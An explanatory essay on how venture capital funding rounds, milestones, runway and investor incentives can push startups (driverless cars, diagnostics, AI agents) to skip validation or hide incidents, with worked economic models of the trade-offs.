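# How venture funding milestones shape safety decisions at AI startups

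## How venture funding works and where safety decisions meet it

Venture capital is money that investment firms put into young private companies, called startups, in return for part of the ownership. Most startups spend more than they earn for years, so their founders have to keep showing investors progress to raise more money before the current funding runs out. Some startups make products that can hurt people, such as driverless cars or blood tests. These companies have to decide when the product can run unsupervised, when to put it on sale and how many people to pay to catch its mistakes, and they often make these decisions a few months before a funding deadline.

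It is hard to establish whether the deadline changes the decision. A company may take a risk after investors demand progress without the demand having caused it, since founders can be reckless even with plenty of cash in the bank. The pressure, the decision and the causal link between them therefore each need their own evidence. The pressure is the easiest of these to show. In *Understanding Venture Capital*, a guide for founders, Sparks warns that investors can push or even force founders into choices that put growth above everything else. This is a practitioner's general account, and it does not show what founders do when the choice is about safety.

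### Rounds, prices and shares

A venture firm picks startups and invests in them, mostly with money from pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions, which are called the fund's limited partners. NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture firms, describes the typical fund as a partnership that lasts ten years, plus extensions. The firm has to turn its shares into cash within that time, and it counts on a few very large successes for most of its return.

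Startups raise this money in funding rounds, selling new shares each time, usually to pay for the next one to two years. The seed round pays for a first product and the first engineers. Series A comes when the company has a product in the market and some evidence of demand, and Series B and C pay for expansion. These labels are loose, and valuations at each stage have risen over time. In 2025 the median valuation before new investment was $16 million in a seed round, $49 million in a Series A and $147 million in a Series B.

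Every funding round has two valuations, one before the new money ("pre-money") and one after it ("post-money"). In NVCA's example, an investor puts $10 million into a company with a pre-money valuation of $40 million, so the post-money valuation is $50 million and the investor owns 20%.

Venture investors, however, usually buy preferred stock, which carries a liquidation preference. If someone buys the company or it closes down, preferred shareholders get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If the company in the example sells for $15 million, the investor takes $10 million and everyone else shares $5 million, although they own 80% of the company. If it sells for $100 million, the investor does better by converting to ordinary shares and taking 20%, or $20 million. Converting pays more whenever the sale price is above $50 million. Some investors negotiate "participating"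 shares, which pay the preference first and then a proportional share of the remainder. Those would pay $11 million in the small sale and $28 million in the large one. Preferences add up across funding rounds, so a startup that has raised $60 million on non-participating terms has to sell for more than $60 million before its founders receive anything for their shares.

Founders dread a down round, a round at a lower share price than the one before. Say the first investor paid $1 a share for 10 million of the company's 50 million shares, and the company now needs $5 million but can get only 50 cents a share. It has to issue 10 million new shares, and the founders and employees go from 80% of the company to 67%. At the old price they would have kept 73%. Most preferred stock also has anti-dilution protection, which gives the earlier investor extra shares on conversion. Under a "full ratchet"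 the investor converts as if the original price had been 50 cents, which doubles the holding to 20 million shares and cuts the founders and employees to 57%. The more common weighted-average formula multiplies the old price by a fraction:

$$\$1 \times \frac{50 + 5}{50 + 10} \approx \$0.92$$

The 5 is the number of shares, in millions, that the new money would have bought at the old price, and the 10 is the number the company issued. The first investor ends up with about 10.9 million shares, and the founders and employees end up with 66% of the company. So in the common case, most of their loss comes from the low price, and the protection clause adds only about one percentage point.

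Down rounds made up 15.9% of American deals in 2025, the highest share in a decade, according to NVCA. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), which covers startups that keep their share records on Carta's software, reports a rate of 11.4% in the first quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 22% in 2023. The two sources differ on both the level and the trend, presumably because they track different companies. A fair guess is that between one in nine and one in six rounds is a down round.

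Investors also get a say in how the company runs. The lead investor in a round usually takes a seat on the board, the group of directors who can hire and fire the chief executive. Preferred shareholders typically get vetoes too. NVCA's list of these covers new fundraising, acquisitions and changes to the company's charter, but not launch dates or the size of the safety team. An investor who wants to change a launch date has to persuade the other directors or threaten to sit out the next round. Directors also see little of the daily work. Gorman and Sahlman, whose research NVCA cites, found that lead investors spend about 80 hours a year on site at each company where they hold a board seat, or roughly an hour and a half a week.

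### Milestones and runway

A milestone is a result that a startup must show to raise its next round of funding. Most milestones are informal, with no signed agreement, so founders guess what the next investor will want to see. *Fund GENEROUSLY to Milestones*, written for founders by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives the conventional advice to raise enough cash to reach a result that increases the company's value. Its examples are a first prototype, a significant sale and a government approval. Only the approval is likely to involve an outsider checking whether the product is safe. A prototype can perform well in a demonstration, and a customer can sign a contract, before anyone has established whether the product is safe.

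An informal milestone can move while a company is working toward it, because no contract fixes it. In *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren't getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026), early-stage investor Roseanne Wincek says that $1 million of annual recurring revenue (the current rate of subscription income, stated per year) used to be enough for a Series A, but a startup now probably needs that much for a decent seed round. American startups raised $42 billion in Series A funding in the first ten months of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, but the number of rounds stayed close to its recent average of 1,200 a year, and the extra money went into larger rounds. Wincek says the one exception is founders who have worked at famous companies, who can raise very large sums with only a slide deck.

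With a contractual milestone, by contrast, the investor agrees to a total and pays it in tranches, each only when the company meets a stated condition. In Stanford eCorner's *VC Startup Relationship* (2002), a recorded talk, the investor Heidi Roizen describes a $3 million deal in which the startup gets $500,000 upfront. By June it must have its product in beta testing and three large companies using it, or the investor owes it nothing more. This pressure is much easier to document because the condition and the sum are written in the contract. The terms are still negotiable. Roizen describes startups that miss one target and ask for the rest of the money anyway, and she argues that a founder is better off pleading that case than having no idea where the next money will come from.

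Both kinds of milestone constrain a company because of its runway, the number of months it can operate at its current net spending before its cash runs out. A company with $12 million that spends a net $0.8 million a month has 15 months. If raising money takes six months, it has to start by month nine and have whatever it plans to show investors ready by then. It will still have $4.8 million at that point, so an outsider might not see any urgency.

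Fairly small changes shift these dates. If testing overruns by three months, the evidence arrives in month 12, leaving three months of cash for a fundraising process that takes six. If the company instead hires a safety team for $0.1 million a month, runway falls to 13.3 months and the evidence is due soon after month seven. A slower fundraising market would have a similar effect. Roizen in 2002 considered a founder lucky to raise a round in eight months, which would put the deadline at month seven even without new hires. Reaching the milestone with no cash left hardly helps a founder, because investors can then dictate the price, as Perkins Coie notes.

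Fifteen months is fairly short by current standards. The usual advice is to expect a new round every 18 to 24 months, and the median gap between seed and Series A was 1.9 years at the end of 2025, according to Walker (2026), in *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*, an analysis of 9,843 rounds on Carta. Nasdaq Private Market's *Fast and Furious* (2026) finds a median of about 1.8 years across all stages in the first half of 2026. The median was about 1.4 years for AI companies (a figure the report dates to 2025, possibly by mistake) and 2.2 years for all others, the longest in ten years. A short gap is not necessarily a sign of desperation, because although AI companies spend cash quickly on computing, investors are also keen to give them more. These medians cover only companies that raised again.

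Many startups that raise a seed round never raise a Series A, or take years to do so. Of those that raised seed money in the last quarter of 2019, 32.6% had raised a Series A two years later, according to *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026). No group since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30%, though the newest have not yet had their two years. Rates have recovered somewhat, with 12.9% of startups from the third quarter of 2024 raising a Series A within one year, the best figure since 2021, according to Carta's *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation*. Reaching a later stage hardly improves a startup's odds, as *Seed Series A and B Startups Fail at Similar Rates* (Walker, 2026) shows. Market conditions, which have little to do with a startup's product, affect its chances more. About 40% of companies that raised a Series A in 2020 reached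 Series B within two years, compared with 10 to 12% of those that raised one in 2022, according to *Series A to Series B Is the Hardest Startup Leap* (Walker, 2026), though the article's summary gives 15%.

Yet startups that miss a round rarely close at once. *Once You Take VC Money You Are Building for Many Years* (Walker, 2025) reports that about 90% of startups are still operating two years after a seed round, although only a quarter have reached Series A. After four years, around 45% have raised again, 30% are still at seed and 22% have closed. Those that survive without a new round presumably cut spending, live on revenue or take bridge financing, which NVCA describes as a note of six to twelve months that usually converts into shares at a discount of 20 to 25%. Because a company can often use these options to push back the date when its runway ends, a short runway does not by itself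 show that a startup had no choice but to launch.

### Four kinds of safety decision

A safety decision is a choice that changes how likely a product is to hurt someone, or how soon other people learn of the danger. The people at risk are often neither owners nor investors and never agreed to the risk, like a pedestrian in front of a driverless car. Harm to them is called third-party harm. Four kinds of safety decision matter most here. Who makes them varies between companies, and the descriptions below are based on ordinary company roles and the funding cycle, not a systematic count.

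**Removing a human supervisor.** At a driverless-vehicle company, driver removal means running on public roads without a safety driver, the person who watches the road and takes over when needed. For an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending payments, the equivalent is letting the agent act before a person has approved. The safety lead normally assembles the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The chief executive decides whether to accept it, and the board may want to approve the date. The decision tends to come up late in the gap between funding rounds, because a car with an empty driver's seat makes a very persuasive demonstration. Removing the supervisor can also be the condition for receiving a tranche of funding. Two of the best-known cases, Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, belonged to large companies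 (General Motors and Uber), so the startup funding cycle only partly applies to them.

**Launching before validation is finished.** Validation is the testing that would show whether a product does what its maker claims. The founder usually decides whether to launch before it is finished, sometimes over the objections of the head of science, and in some markets a regulator has to agree. The decision is most pressing before Series A, when investors start to expect a product on sale. If the company with 15 months of runway has a clinical study that ends in month 14, it won't have the full results by month nine, when it needs evidence to show investors. It can raise money on partial results, cut its spending, or start selling and show investors the sales.

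A startup can outgrow its controls without anyone deciding that it should. A payments startup, for example, might double its customers while its fraud team stays the same size, as a result of many separate budget choices. The founder sets the growth target, the board approves the budget, and the head of compliance asks for staff and may not get them. This tends to happen after Series B or C, when investors have just paid for expansion and runway is long. The cause is therefore more likely to be the growth that the founder promised in the last round, or will need for the next, than a shortage of cash.

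**Disclosing or hiding an incident.** Accidents can happen at any point in the funding cycle, but admitting one probably hurts the company most while it is raising money. Investors spend weeks or months checking a company before they commit, and bad news during that time can lower the price or end the talks. An engineer or the safety lead usually knows first. The chief executive, with lawyers, then decides what to tell regulators and the public, and whether to tell the board. If the company hides the accident, it also deceives the investors who wanted faster growth.

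## How a funding deadline can reward skipping safety work

Venture investors fund startups for a year or two at a time largely so that they can limit their losses by refusing more money to a company that is doing badly. This option is valuable to investors, but it also gives founders a reason to make the company look better than it is.

Investors cannot see directly whether a product will succeed, so they use milestones to decide whether to keep funding it. The founder knows more about the product and can influence the results. If the results fall just short of what the investor wants, the founder may lose the company, whereas slightly better results would give it another year or two. A founder near that threshold therefore has a strong incentive to make short-term results look better without improving the underlying business, which economists call window dressing. For example, a founder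 might offer steep discounts in March so that April's sales arrive before a board meeting. Launching a product before finishing its tests can serve the same purpose, since the faults may only turn up after the deadline.

### Contracts that discourage window dressing

Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, model a venture capitalist who funds a project in stages and can abandon it after seeing its short-term performance. The entrepreneur can inflate that performance. If the investor holds an ordinary mix of debt and shares, the entrepreneur always does so, according to an earlier version of the paper, Cornelli and Yosha (1997), *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt*. Their remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Inflated results make the investor less likely to abandon the project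 but more likely to convert, and conversion gives the investor a large part of the company.

In a hypothetical example, an honest founder has a 60% chance of getting past the investor's review, and window dressing raises it to 70%. If the founder's stake in a surviving project is worth $10 million, window dressing raises its expected value (the value multiplied by its probability) from $6 million to $7 million. Now suppose the investor holds a convertible loan that cuts the founder's stake to $5 million on conversion, and window dressing raises the chance of conversion from 20% to 50%. The honest founder then has a 40% chance of $10 million and a 20% chance of $5 million, for an expected value of $5 million. Window dressing lowers that to $4.5 million.

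Venture investors usually hold convertible preferred shares already, so if conversion solved the problem, window dressing should be rare. That seems doubtful, because *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found more fraud at newly public companies with venture backing than at those without it. But fraud is more extreme than window dressing, and the conversion terms investors actually use may differ from those the theory calls for.

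Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, gives a reason why a sensible contract might leave some of the incentive in place. In this model investors can replace the founder with a professional manager. A founder with no money of their own raises capital from investors who expect only to break even, then chooses how hard to work and how much to manipulate. Nobody can observe the founder's skill, only a performance measure that comes out high or low. Skilled founders always get a high result, unskilled ones get it only through manipulation, and investors replace anyone with a low result. The founder values staying in charge at an amount *B* and receives an exit package *Y* on being replaced. The probability that an unskilled founder passes for a skilled one is then

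$$m = \frac{(1-a)(B-Y)}{k}$$

where *a* is the probability that the founder turns out to be skilled and *k* measures how costly it is to manipulate the result. An exit package as large as *B* removes the incentive completely, because the founder loses nothing by leaving. Founders who need little outside money choose a contract like this. Those who need a lot cannot, because money promised to a departing founder can't also go to the investors, who would then refuse to fund the company. They have to settle for a smaller package, and the investors know that some manipulation will follow.

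In Laux's numerical example, *a* is 0.6, *B* is 2, *k* is 1.6 and the largest exit package the founder can afford is 1.39. That makes *m* about 15%, so investors replace the founder 34% of the time when they should do so 40% of the time. The two sides can't fix this by renegotiating later, because a larger exit package would leave investors with less than they put in and the founder has no money to compensate them.

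The same reasoning applies when investors decide whether to fund the next stage instead of whether to keep the founder. The more money the next stage needs, the more the founder manipulates and the more often investors fund a bad project, even though good decisions matter most when the sums are large. Convertibles don't help in Laux's model. They discourage manipulation by diluting a founder who reports a good result, but the dilution also reduces the reward for hard work, an effect that Cornelli and Yosha's model leaves out.

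Laux expects more manipulation in fields such as AI and biotechnology, where outsiders struggle to judge the performance metrics, but this prediction still needs testing. The closest evidence in the paper is a 2004 study by Guedj and Scharfstein. It found that drug companies with a single product moved candidates into the next phase of clinical trials more often than diversified companies did, and that these candidates were much less likely to succeed there. The pattern fits the model, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that people at a one-drug company believe too strongly in their drug.

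These models describe founders misleading investors, so applying them to safety takes some care. They assume that window dressing leaves the product unchanged, and Laux assumes that it costs the founder something. But skipping a safety test makes the product more dangerous and saves money. So a founder who is short of cash probably has more reason to skip a test than to inflate a sales figure.

Founders would not necessarily behave better if investors handed over all the money at the start. Yung (2019), in *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing*, finds that staging can lead to either more or less manipulation than funding given all at once. Staging could reduce manipulation because a founder has less to gain from exaggerating in a pitch for the first $5 million than in a single pitch for $20 million. Yung also finds "manipulation persistence", meaning that what a founder does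 in early rounds affects how much manipulation follows. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) reports a similar result for two rounds of funding, and adds that measures against fraud are more effective when regulators direct them at the first round. If safety shortcuts work the same way, the seed round may matter more than its size suggests.

### Safety work is hard to measure

Funding pressure also affects which work gets done. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. It mostly assumes that the burden of effort on the worker depends on total attention across all tasks, so a bigger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Its best-known example is a plan to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics of such plans expect teachers to drill the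 tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when some of the output can be measured well.

Safety work at a startup is harder to measure than customer growth because its benefit is often an accident that didn't happen. A founder who spends a month on testing instead of growth may have nothing to show investors except a later launch date. Investors who reward what they can count can therefore discourage safety work even if they aren't hostile to it.

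A fixed wage would do little here, because a founder's reward comes from shares whose value depends on raising the next round. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other main suggestion is to split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone whose pay depends less on results. A startup could hire a head of safety on a plain salary, with no bonus for launching on time. But the founder would still control the budget and the launch date, so the split probably achieves little unless the head of safety can block a launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that an employer can restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the neglected one. For a startup, this could be a rule against selling the product until a particular study is complete.

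### Launch now or validate first

Suppose a startup has six months of cash left and has not finished validating its product. If it launches now, there is a 10% chance of an accident that closes the company. Validating first would cut that chance to 1%, but the company would survive the wait only with probability *q*. The founder's stake will be worth $50 million if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. For simplicity, assume that a company that launches without an accident always succeeds.

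Launching now gives the founder an expected 0.90 × $50 million, or $45 million. Waiting gives *q* × 0.99 × $50 million, or $49.5 million times *q*. Waiting therefore pays only if

$$q > \frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 0.91$$

At *q* = 0.4, waiting is worth $19.8 million to the founder, less than half the expected value of launching. Launching also gives a 90% chance of keeping the company, compared with just under 40% for waiting, so even a cautious founder who mainly wants the company to survive would launch.

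The $50 million cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the two accident probabilities. If launching early carried a 50% chance of ruin, the threshold would fall to about 0.51. If it carried a 1% chance and validation cut this to 0.1%, the threshold would rise to 0.99, and the founder would launch early to avoid even a 2% chance of running out of money. The incentive to skip validation is therefore strongest when accidents are rare, even if they would be severe.

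Waiting can also cost the founder money even if the company survives. Suppose the startup is certain to survive, but only through a down round that leaves the founder's stake a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. This is about the same proportional drop as the fall from 73% to 66% in the earlier down-round example. Waiting is then worth about $44.6 million, still slightly less than launching.

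Now suppose that each accident also costs people outside the company $200 million. Their expected loss is $20 million if the startup launches now, and $0.8 million if it waits and *q* is 0.4. The founder's calculation includes neither figure, because a ruinous accident reduces the founder's stake to zero whether the victims lose $2 million or $200 million.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but do not ordinarily have to pay the company's debts, which keeps the victims' loss out of their calculations. The victims can sue the company, but the startup in the earlier runway example had only $4.8 million with six months of cash left, or 2.4% of what they lost. Insurance might add to that amount. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls parties "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what they legally owe for harm they cause, and a startup near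 the end of its runway is close to a pure case.

The table shows what would change if the founder had to pay the $200 million personally.

| Choice | Founder's expected stake | Outsiders' expected loss | Founder's expected result if liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | $45.0 million | $20.0 million | $25.0 million |
| Wait, *q* = 0.8 | $39.6 million | $1.6 million | $38.0 million |
| Wait, *q* = 0.4 | $19.8 million | $0.8 million | $19.0 million |

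Full liability would lower the threshold from 0.91 to about 0.53. A founder with an 80% chance of surviving the wait would then wait instead of launching, so limited liability changes that founder's decision. At *q* = 0.4, the founder would launch even under full liability, and waiting would become the better choice only if the loss per accident exceeded about $262 million. If a company is short enough of cash, giving it more time may do more than making its founder pay for accidents.

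### Borrowing to buy time

A startup can get more time by taking on venture debt. *Venture Debt* (Morse, 2024) explains that this is a loan to a startup that usually already has venture investors, and that the lender expects to be repaid from the next funding round. In the launch example, finishing the validation would be worthwhile if a loan raised *q* from 0.4 to 0.95.

However, a loan can also make the founder want to take more risk. Davis, Morse and Wang (2018), in *The Leveraging of Silicon Valley*, model a founder who cares about money and also about the company's survival. The founder can pick a safe strategy or a risky one that is worth more on average but is more likely to close the company. Someone who owns only a small stake plays safe, because most of the extra money would go to other people. The founder takes the risk only if

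$$\text{founder's share} \geq \frac{b}{G}$$

where *b* reflects how much the founder values survival and *G* how much shareholders gain from extra risk. Borrowing instead of selling new shares leaves the founder with a larger share. It can also increase *G*, because the lender bears part of the loss if the gamble fails. In some cases the venture capitalist in the model does best by having the startup borrow so much that it will close unless the founder takes the risk.

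The finding on whether venture debt makes startups fail reversed between two versions of the same paper. In the 2018 draft, an extra $125,000 of venture debt was associated with a 6% higher likelihood of closing. In the 2020 version, Davis, Morse and Wang report that venture debt reduces the rate of closure by 1.6 to 4.4% and increases successful exits by 4.3 to 5.3%. Morse adopts the later result in a review, noting that venture capitalists tend to steer their more promising companies towards lenders, which makes any effect of the debt itself harder to isolate. Venture debt may well make founders bolder, but there is no good reason to think it makes startups fail more often.

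These papers are about business risk, such as going after a bigger market, and do not measure accidents. A founder could take more business risk and still test the product properly. The repayment schedule may affect safety more directly. Davis and colleagues describe typical loans as running two to three years, with interest-only payments for about the first six months and monthly principal repayments after that. A startup that borrows to finish its validation gets some relief at first, but if the work overruns, the repayments start to shorten its runway again.

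### Where the argument breaks

The launch example assumes that only a ruinous accident can stop the company from succeeding after an early launch. But a smaller accident might scare off the investors in the next round. Suppose there is a further 30% chance of this if the startup launches now, and 3% if it validates first. Launching is then worth $30 million instead of $45 million, and the threshold falls to about 0.63. This risk restrains a founder only if the accident is likely to happen, and to become known, before the round closes. It also does little to restrain a founder who expects to run out of money anyway. At *q* = 0.4, an early launch would have to fail more than 60% of the time for waiting to be better.

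Many founders also care about whether they hurt people, and this affects the calculation in the same way as personal liability. At *q* = 0.8, a founder who would give up $60 million to avoid causing the accident would choose to wait. Some founders would not launch for any amount of money, so they have no threshold. But caring about harm doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the danger. A founder who sincerely believes that the risk of launching now is 2% when it is really 10% has a threshold of 0.99, and can launch early with a clear conscience, without the validation work that would have exposed the mistake.

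Investors also have trouble telling from a company's record whether it skipped validation. If they could tell and refused to fund the company for it, launching early would gain the founder nothing. If an investor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the startup validated its product, a launch without an accident raises that probability only to 52%, because most unvalidated launches also avoid accidents.

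Watching the company's performance more closely might not help either. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models an investor who follows a noisy performance measure and stops funding a startup when confidence in it falls low enough. A weak startup can spend resources to imitate a strong one. If its founder is patient enough to think this worthwhile, it imitates hardest when the investor is about to stop funding, which may be why some startups report impressive results shortly before their investors pull out. When the investor can act quickly, an extremely precise measure is about as useless as no measure, because the weak startup responds by imitating the strong one almost perfectly.

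That result depends on whether the startup can fake the measure. An investor who asked for a finished study from an independent laboratory would be much harder to fool. But the investor would have to want the startup to wait for the study, and a fund that owns shares in dozens of other companies may prefer the risk of going ahead without it.

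## Why venture investors favour bigger risks than founders

A venture fund with shares in dozens of companies can survive losing most of them, while a founder usually has only one. How much this matters for safety depends on how investors use their influence. For about thirty years, most economists have described investors as supervisors who keep founders in line, but in a newer account, investors persuade cautious founders to take bigger risks.

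### Monitoring or persuading

The older account, which began with the economist William Sahlman in 1990, treats the usual venture terms as protection against founders who oversell their company, or who slack off and spend the money on perks. Preferred shares deter founders who doubt their own company, because the founder bears more of the loss if it sells for a low price. Staged funding and a board seat keep the founder in check after the deal, and are also supposed to let the investor restrain one who takes too many risks.

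Broughman and Wansley argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023) that venture investors want more risk than founders do. They also doubt that investors still supervise founders much. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founding chief executives had been replaced within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had brought in an outsider as chief executive within four years. The samples differ, so the true fall may be smaller, but founders also keep control of their boards for longer than they used to.

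The usual explanation for why venture funds supervise founders less is that they now compete harder for the best startups. But if supervision makes a company more valuable, a fund could compete by supervising and paying a higher price. Broughman and Wansley argue that a higher price leaves the founder owning more of a single risky company, and that this extra ownership isn't worth much to someone worried about losing everything.

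Venture investors have financial reasons to favour risk. In figures from one large backer of venture funds, about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns, and the most successful funds had more losing investments than the others. Fund managers also typically keep 20% of the profits without sharing the losses. So, according to Broughman and Wansley, investors offer founders a bargain. In return for pursuing a high-risk strategy, founders can sell some shares early if the company grows, keep their jobs if it struggles, and get a soft landing if it fails, such as a new job or a sale to a larger company that mainly wants the staff. No contract guarantees these benefits, so investors need a reputation for being "founder-friendly".

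### The two-round model

In their model, a startup raises $10 million in each of two rounds, and the founder chooses a strategy after the first. The cautious strategy makes the company worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, all equally likely, for an average of $33 million. The bold strategy makes it worth nothing half the time and otherwise $50 million or $150 million with equal probability, for an average of $50 million. The founder has no other wealth and values money by its square root, so $100 million is only twice as good as $25 million.

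If the investor holds ordinary shares, the founder prefers the cautious strategy, which scores about 4.4 on this scale against 4.2 for the bold one. The result reverses if the investor holds participating preferred shares, which take back the $20 million first and then a share of the rest. The cautious strategy now pays the founder nothing in two of the four cases, just as the bold one does, and very little in a third. The scores become

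$$\frac{\sqrt{5}+\sqrt{55}}{4} \approx 2.4 \quad \text{(cautious)}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{120}}{4} \approx 3.9 \quad \text{(bold)}$$

where the numbers under the roots are the founder's payouts in millions, before a deduction for the first-round investor's share that affects both strategies equally. In the older account the liquidation preference protects the investor from a founder who promises too much. Here it also makes a modest success nearly worthless to the founder, who may as well try for a huge one.

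The more common non-participating shares have a mixed effect on risk-taking. Take the earlier example of an investor who paid $10 million for 20% of a company. If the company could sell for exactly $10 million, the ordinary shareholders would get nothing, so they would prefer an even chance of a $20 million sale or no sale. If it could sell for $50 million, they would get $40 million. An even chance of a $30 million or $70 million sale would give them either $20 million or $56 million, an average of $38 million, so they would do better on average by taking the certain sale. The preference therefore encourages gambling mainly at companies that are doing badly. Broughman and Wansley accept that non-participating shares can discourage risk in the middle of the range, but think this rarely matters because most startups never sell at a profit.

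The preference gives the founder a reason to gamble, but it also makes the deal less attractive. Investors can offset this with friendly terms. In the model, a supervising investor raises the founder's expected payout from $30 million to $31.25 million by fixing badly run companies, but may also take away the founder's job, which the founder values at $2 million. After an adjustment for risk, the supervisor's offer is worth $14.70 million to the founder and the friendly investor's $14.74 million, which is almost the same. If the friendly investor also agrees to buy $2 million of the founder's shares when the first stage goes well, that offer rises to $17.20 million. The investor pays a fair price for the shares, so the purchase costs it nothing on average.

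Broughman and Wansley deliberately chose numbers that produce a tie. Their model shows that a sensible founder could turn down useful supervision, but it doesn't estimate how many founders do.

### Fast growth and defiance of regulators

Outsiders rarely hear what investors tell founders in private, so most of the evidence comes from public advice and how startups behave. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, recommends "blitzscaling", which means putting speed ahead of efficiency even when the outcome is uncertain. Hoffman tells founders to vet job candidates less carefully, launch products that embarrass them and ignore problems that won't threaten the company soon. His example is PayPal, which started processing payments without a solution to card fraud or illegal transactions. It absorbed the fraud losses and put off dealing with illegal transactions.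 Hoffman thinks PayPal's ignorance was an advantage, because bankers knew they had to prevent fraud first and so never tried anything similar.

Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance startup Zenefits, recalls pressure from an investor to hire faster. He told a director from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that the company planned to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014, and the director replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits also let people sell insurance without a licence. The higher target could plausibly have contributed to this, but the exchange was about headcount, and Broughman and Wansley give no evidence that the director wanted anyone to skip licensing.

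Other startups broke the rules as part of their business plan. Airbnb ignored restrictions on short-term rentals, and Uber defied local taxi regulations. They grew quickly, asked their customers to lobby for them and often got the law changed. Aereo, which rented out antennas for watching broadcast television online, lost in the Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November. A fund can absorb several failures like Aereo if it also owns part of a company like Uber, on which the venture firm Benchmark made $5.8 billion. The founder of a failed startup has no such success to offset the loss, and may be personally at risk for ordering employees to break the law.

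The clearest evidence of investors choosing risk comes from a lawsuit over the sale of Good Technology, which made security software for mobile devices. In March 2015 the company turned down $825 million because it expected to be worth more on the stock market. Its results then disappointed, its cash was running low and it postponed the listing. One director, whose fund held both ordinary and preferred shares, urged a quick sale. Another, from a fund with preferred shares, would not accept less than $1.5 billion. The chief executive, whose options would pay only if the price was high, sided with the second director. The company sold for $425 million that September, and ordinary shareholders, who received $40 million of it, sued. The judge saw evidence that the directors' own financial interests had made them more risk-seeking than loyal directors would be. The case settled for $52 million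 before trial, so the court never decided whether this was true. The dispute also concerned only the timing of a sale, and nobody's safety was at stake.

### A fund with 20 companies

Investors' and founders' interests can diverge widely. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 startups. Under a cautious strategy, each startup has a 50% chance of returning three times the investment. Under a bold one, each has a 5% chance of returning 60 times the investment. Startups that fail return nothing under either strategy. The fund can expect to get back 1.5 times its money if the startups are cautious and 3 times if they are bold.

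If the companies' fortunes are independent, the chance that at least one bold company succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

and a single success returns $300 million, three times the whole fund. A cautious fund could match that only if all 20 companies succeeded, which has a chance of about one in a million. The bold fund does have a 36% chance of losing everything, but its limited partners also hold many other investments. If the managers keep 20% of any profit, they can expect about $47 million from the bold strategy and $10 million from the cautious one.

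Under the bold strategy, however, each founder has a 95% chance of getting nothing. Suppose a founder's stake pays $10 million in a cautious success and $200 million in a bold one. The bold strategy pays twice as much on average. But to a founder who values money by its square root, it is worth only as much as a guaranteed $0.5 million, compared with $2.5 million for the cautious one. If the founder sells a tenth of the stake to the fund for $1 million, a fair price, before anyone knows the outcome, the bold strategy becomes worth as much as a guaranteed $2.6 million, and the founder agrees to it.

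Neither side has counted harm to third parties. Suppose an accident would cost outsiders $200 million, as in the earlier launch example, and has a 1% chance of happening at a cautious company and a 10% chance at a bold one. To keep the returns unchanged, assume that accidents happen only at companies that would fail anyway and cannot pay for the damage.

| Total for all 20 companies | Cautious | Bold |
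|---|---|---|
| Fund's expected proceeds | $150 million | $300 million |
| Founders' expected proceeds | $100 million | $200 million |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $40 million | $400 million |

On average, the bold strategy makes the fund and the founders $250 million better off and costs everyone else $360 million. The accident figures are invented, and a successful product may benefit its customers by more than they pay for it, so the strategy could produce a net gain overall. But the fund and the founders would choose it either way.

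The two-round model also leaves out harm to others. Its founder weighs the expected payout, the risk and the pleasure of running the company, while its investor considers only the payout. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that some harm appears only after the investors have sold their shares, and that some falls on outsiders because the company can't pay. In *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarising their article, they warn that society may bear risks it never agreed to.

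### Selling costs and overselling

Investors might favour bigger risks than founders even if founders had no fear of losing everything. *Risky Business* (Norbäck, Persson and Tåg, 2024) reaches this result in a model where both sides care only about average profit. A venture fund has to sell its shares before its term ends, which is expensive, but it pays that cost only if the company succeeds. In the paper's example, one strategy yields 50 for certain and another yields 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, so an independent founder is indifferent between them. With a selling cost of 10, the safe strategy is worth 40 to a venture-backed company and the risky one is worth 45, because the risky strategy incurs the cost only half the time.

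More generally, the company chooses how aggressively to expand, *s*, to maximise

$$(1-s)\,(\pi(s)-C)$$

where 1 − *s* is the probability of success, π(*s*) the profit from success and *C* the selling cost. If π(*s*) is simply 100*s*, the best choice without a selling cost is 0.5. A cost of 10 raises it to 0.55, so the chance of success falls from 50% to 45%.

The way funds pay their managers also encourages bigger risks. The limited partners typically get their money back plus 8% a year before the managers share in the profit, but the managers lose nothing if the company fails and that target is missed. This effect disappears when selling costs nothing, or when returns are so high that the 8% no longer matters. Norbäck and colleagues therefore expect the effect to be strongest in a fund's early deals, before the fund has had a big success. Bank loans also encourage risk in their model, but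 less so, because the interest rate is below 8% and the founder has to put in some money too. They offer no data on the size of these effects.

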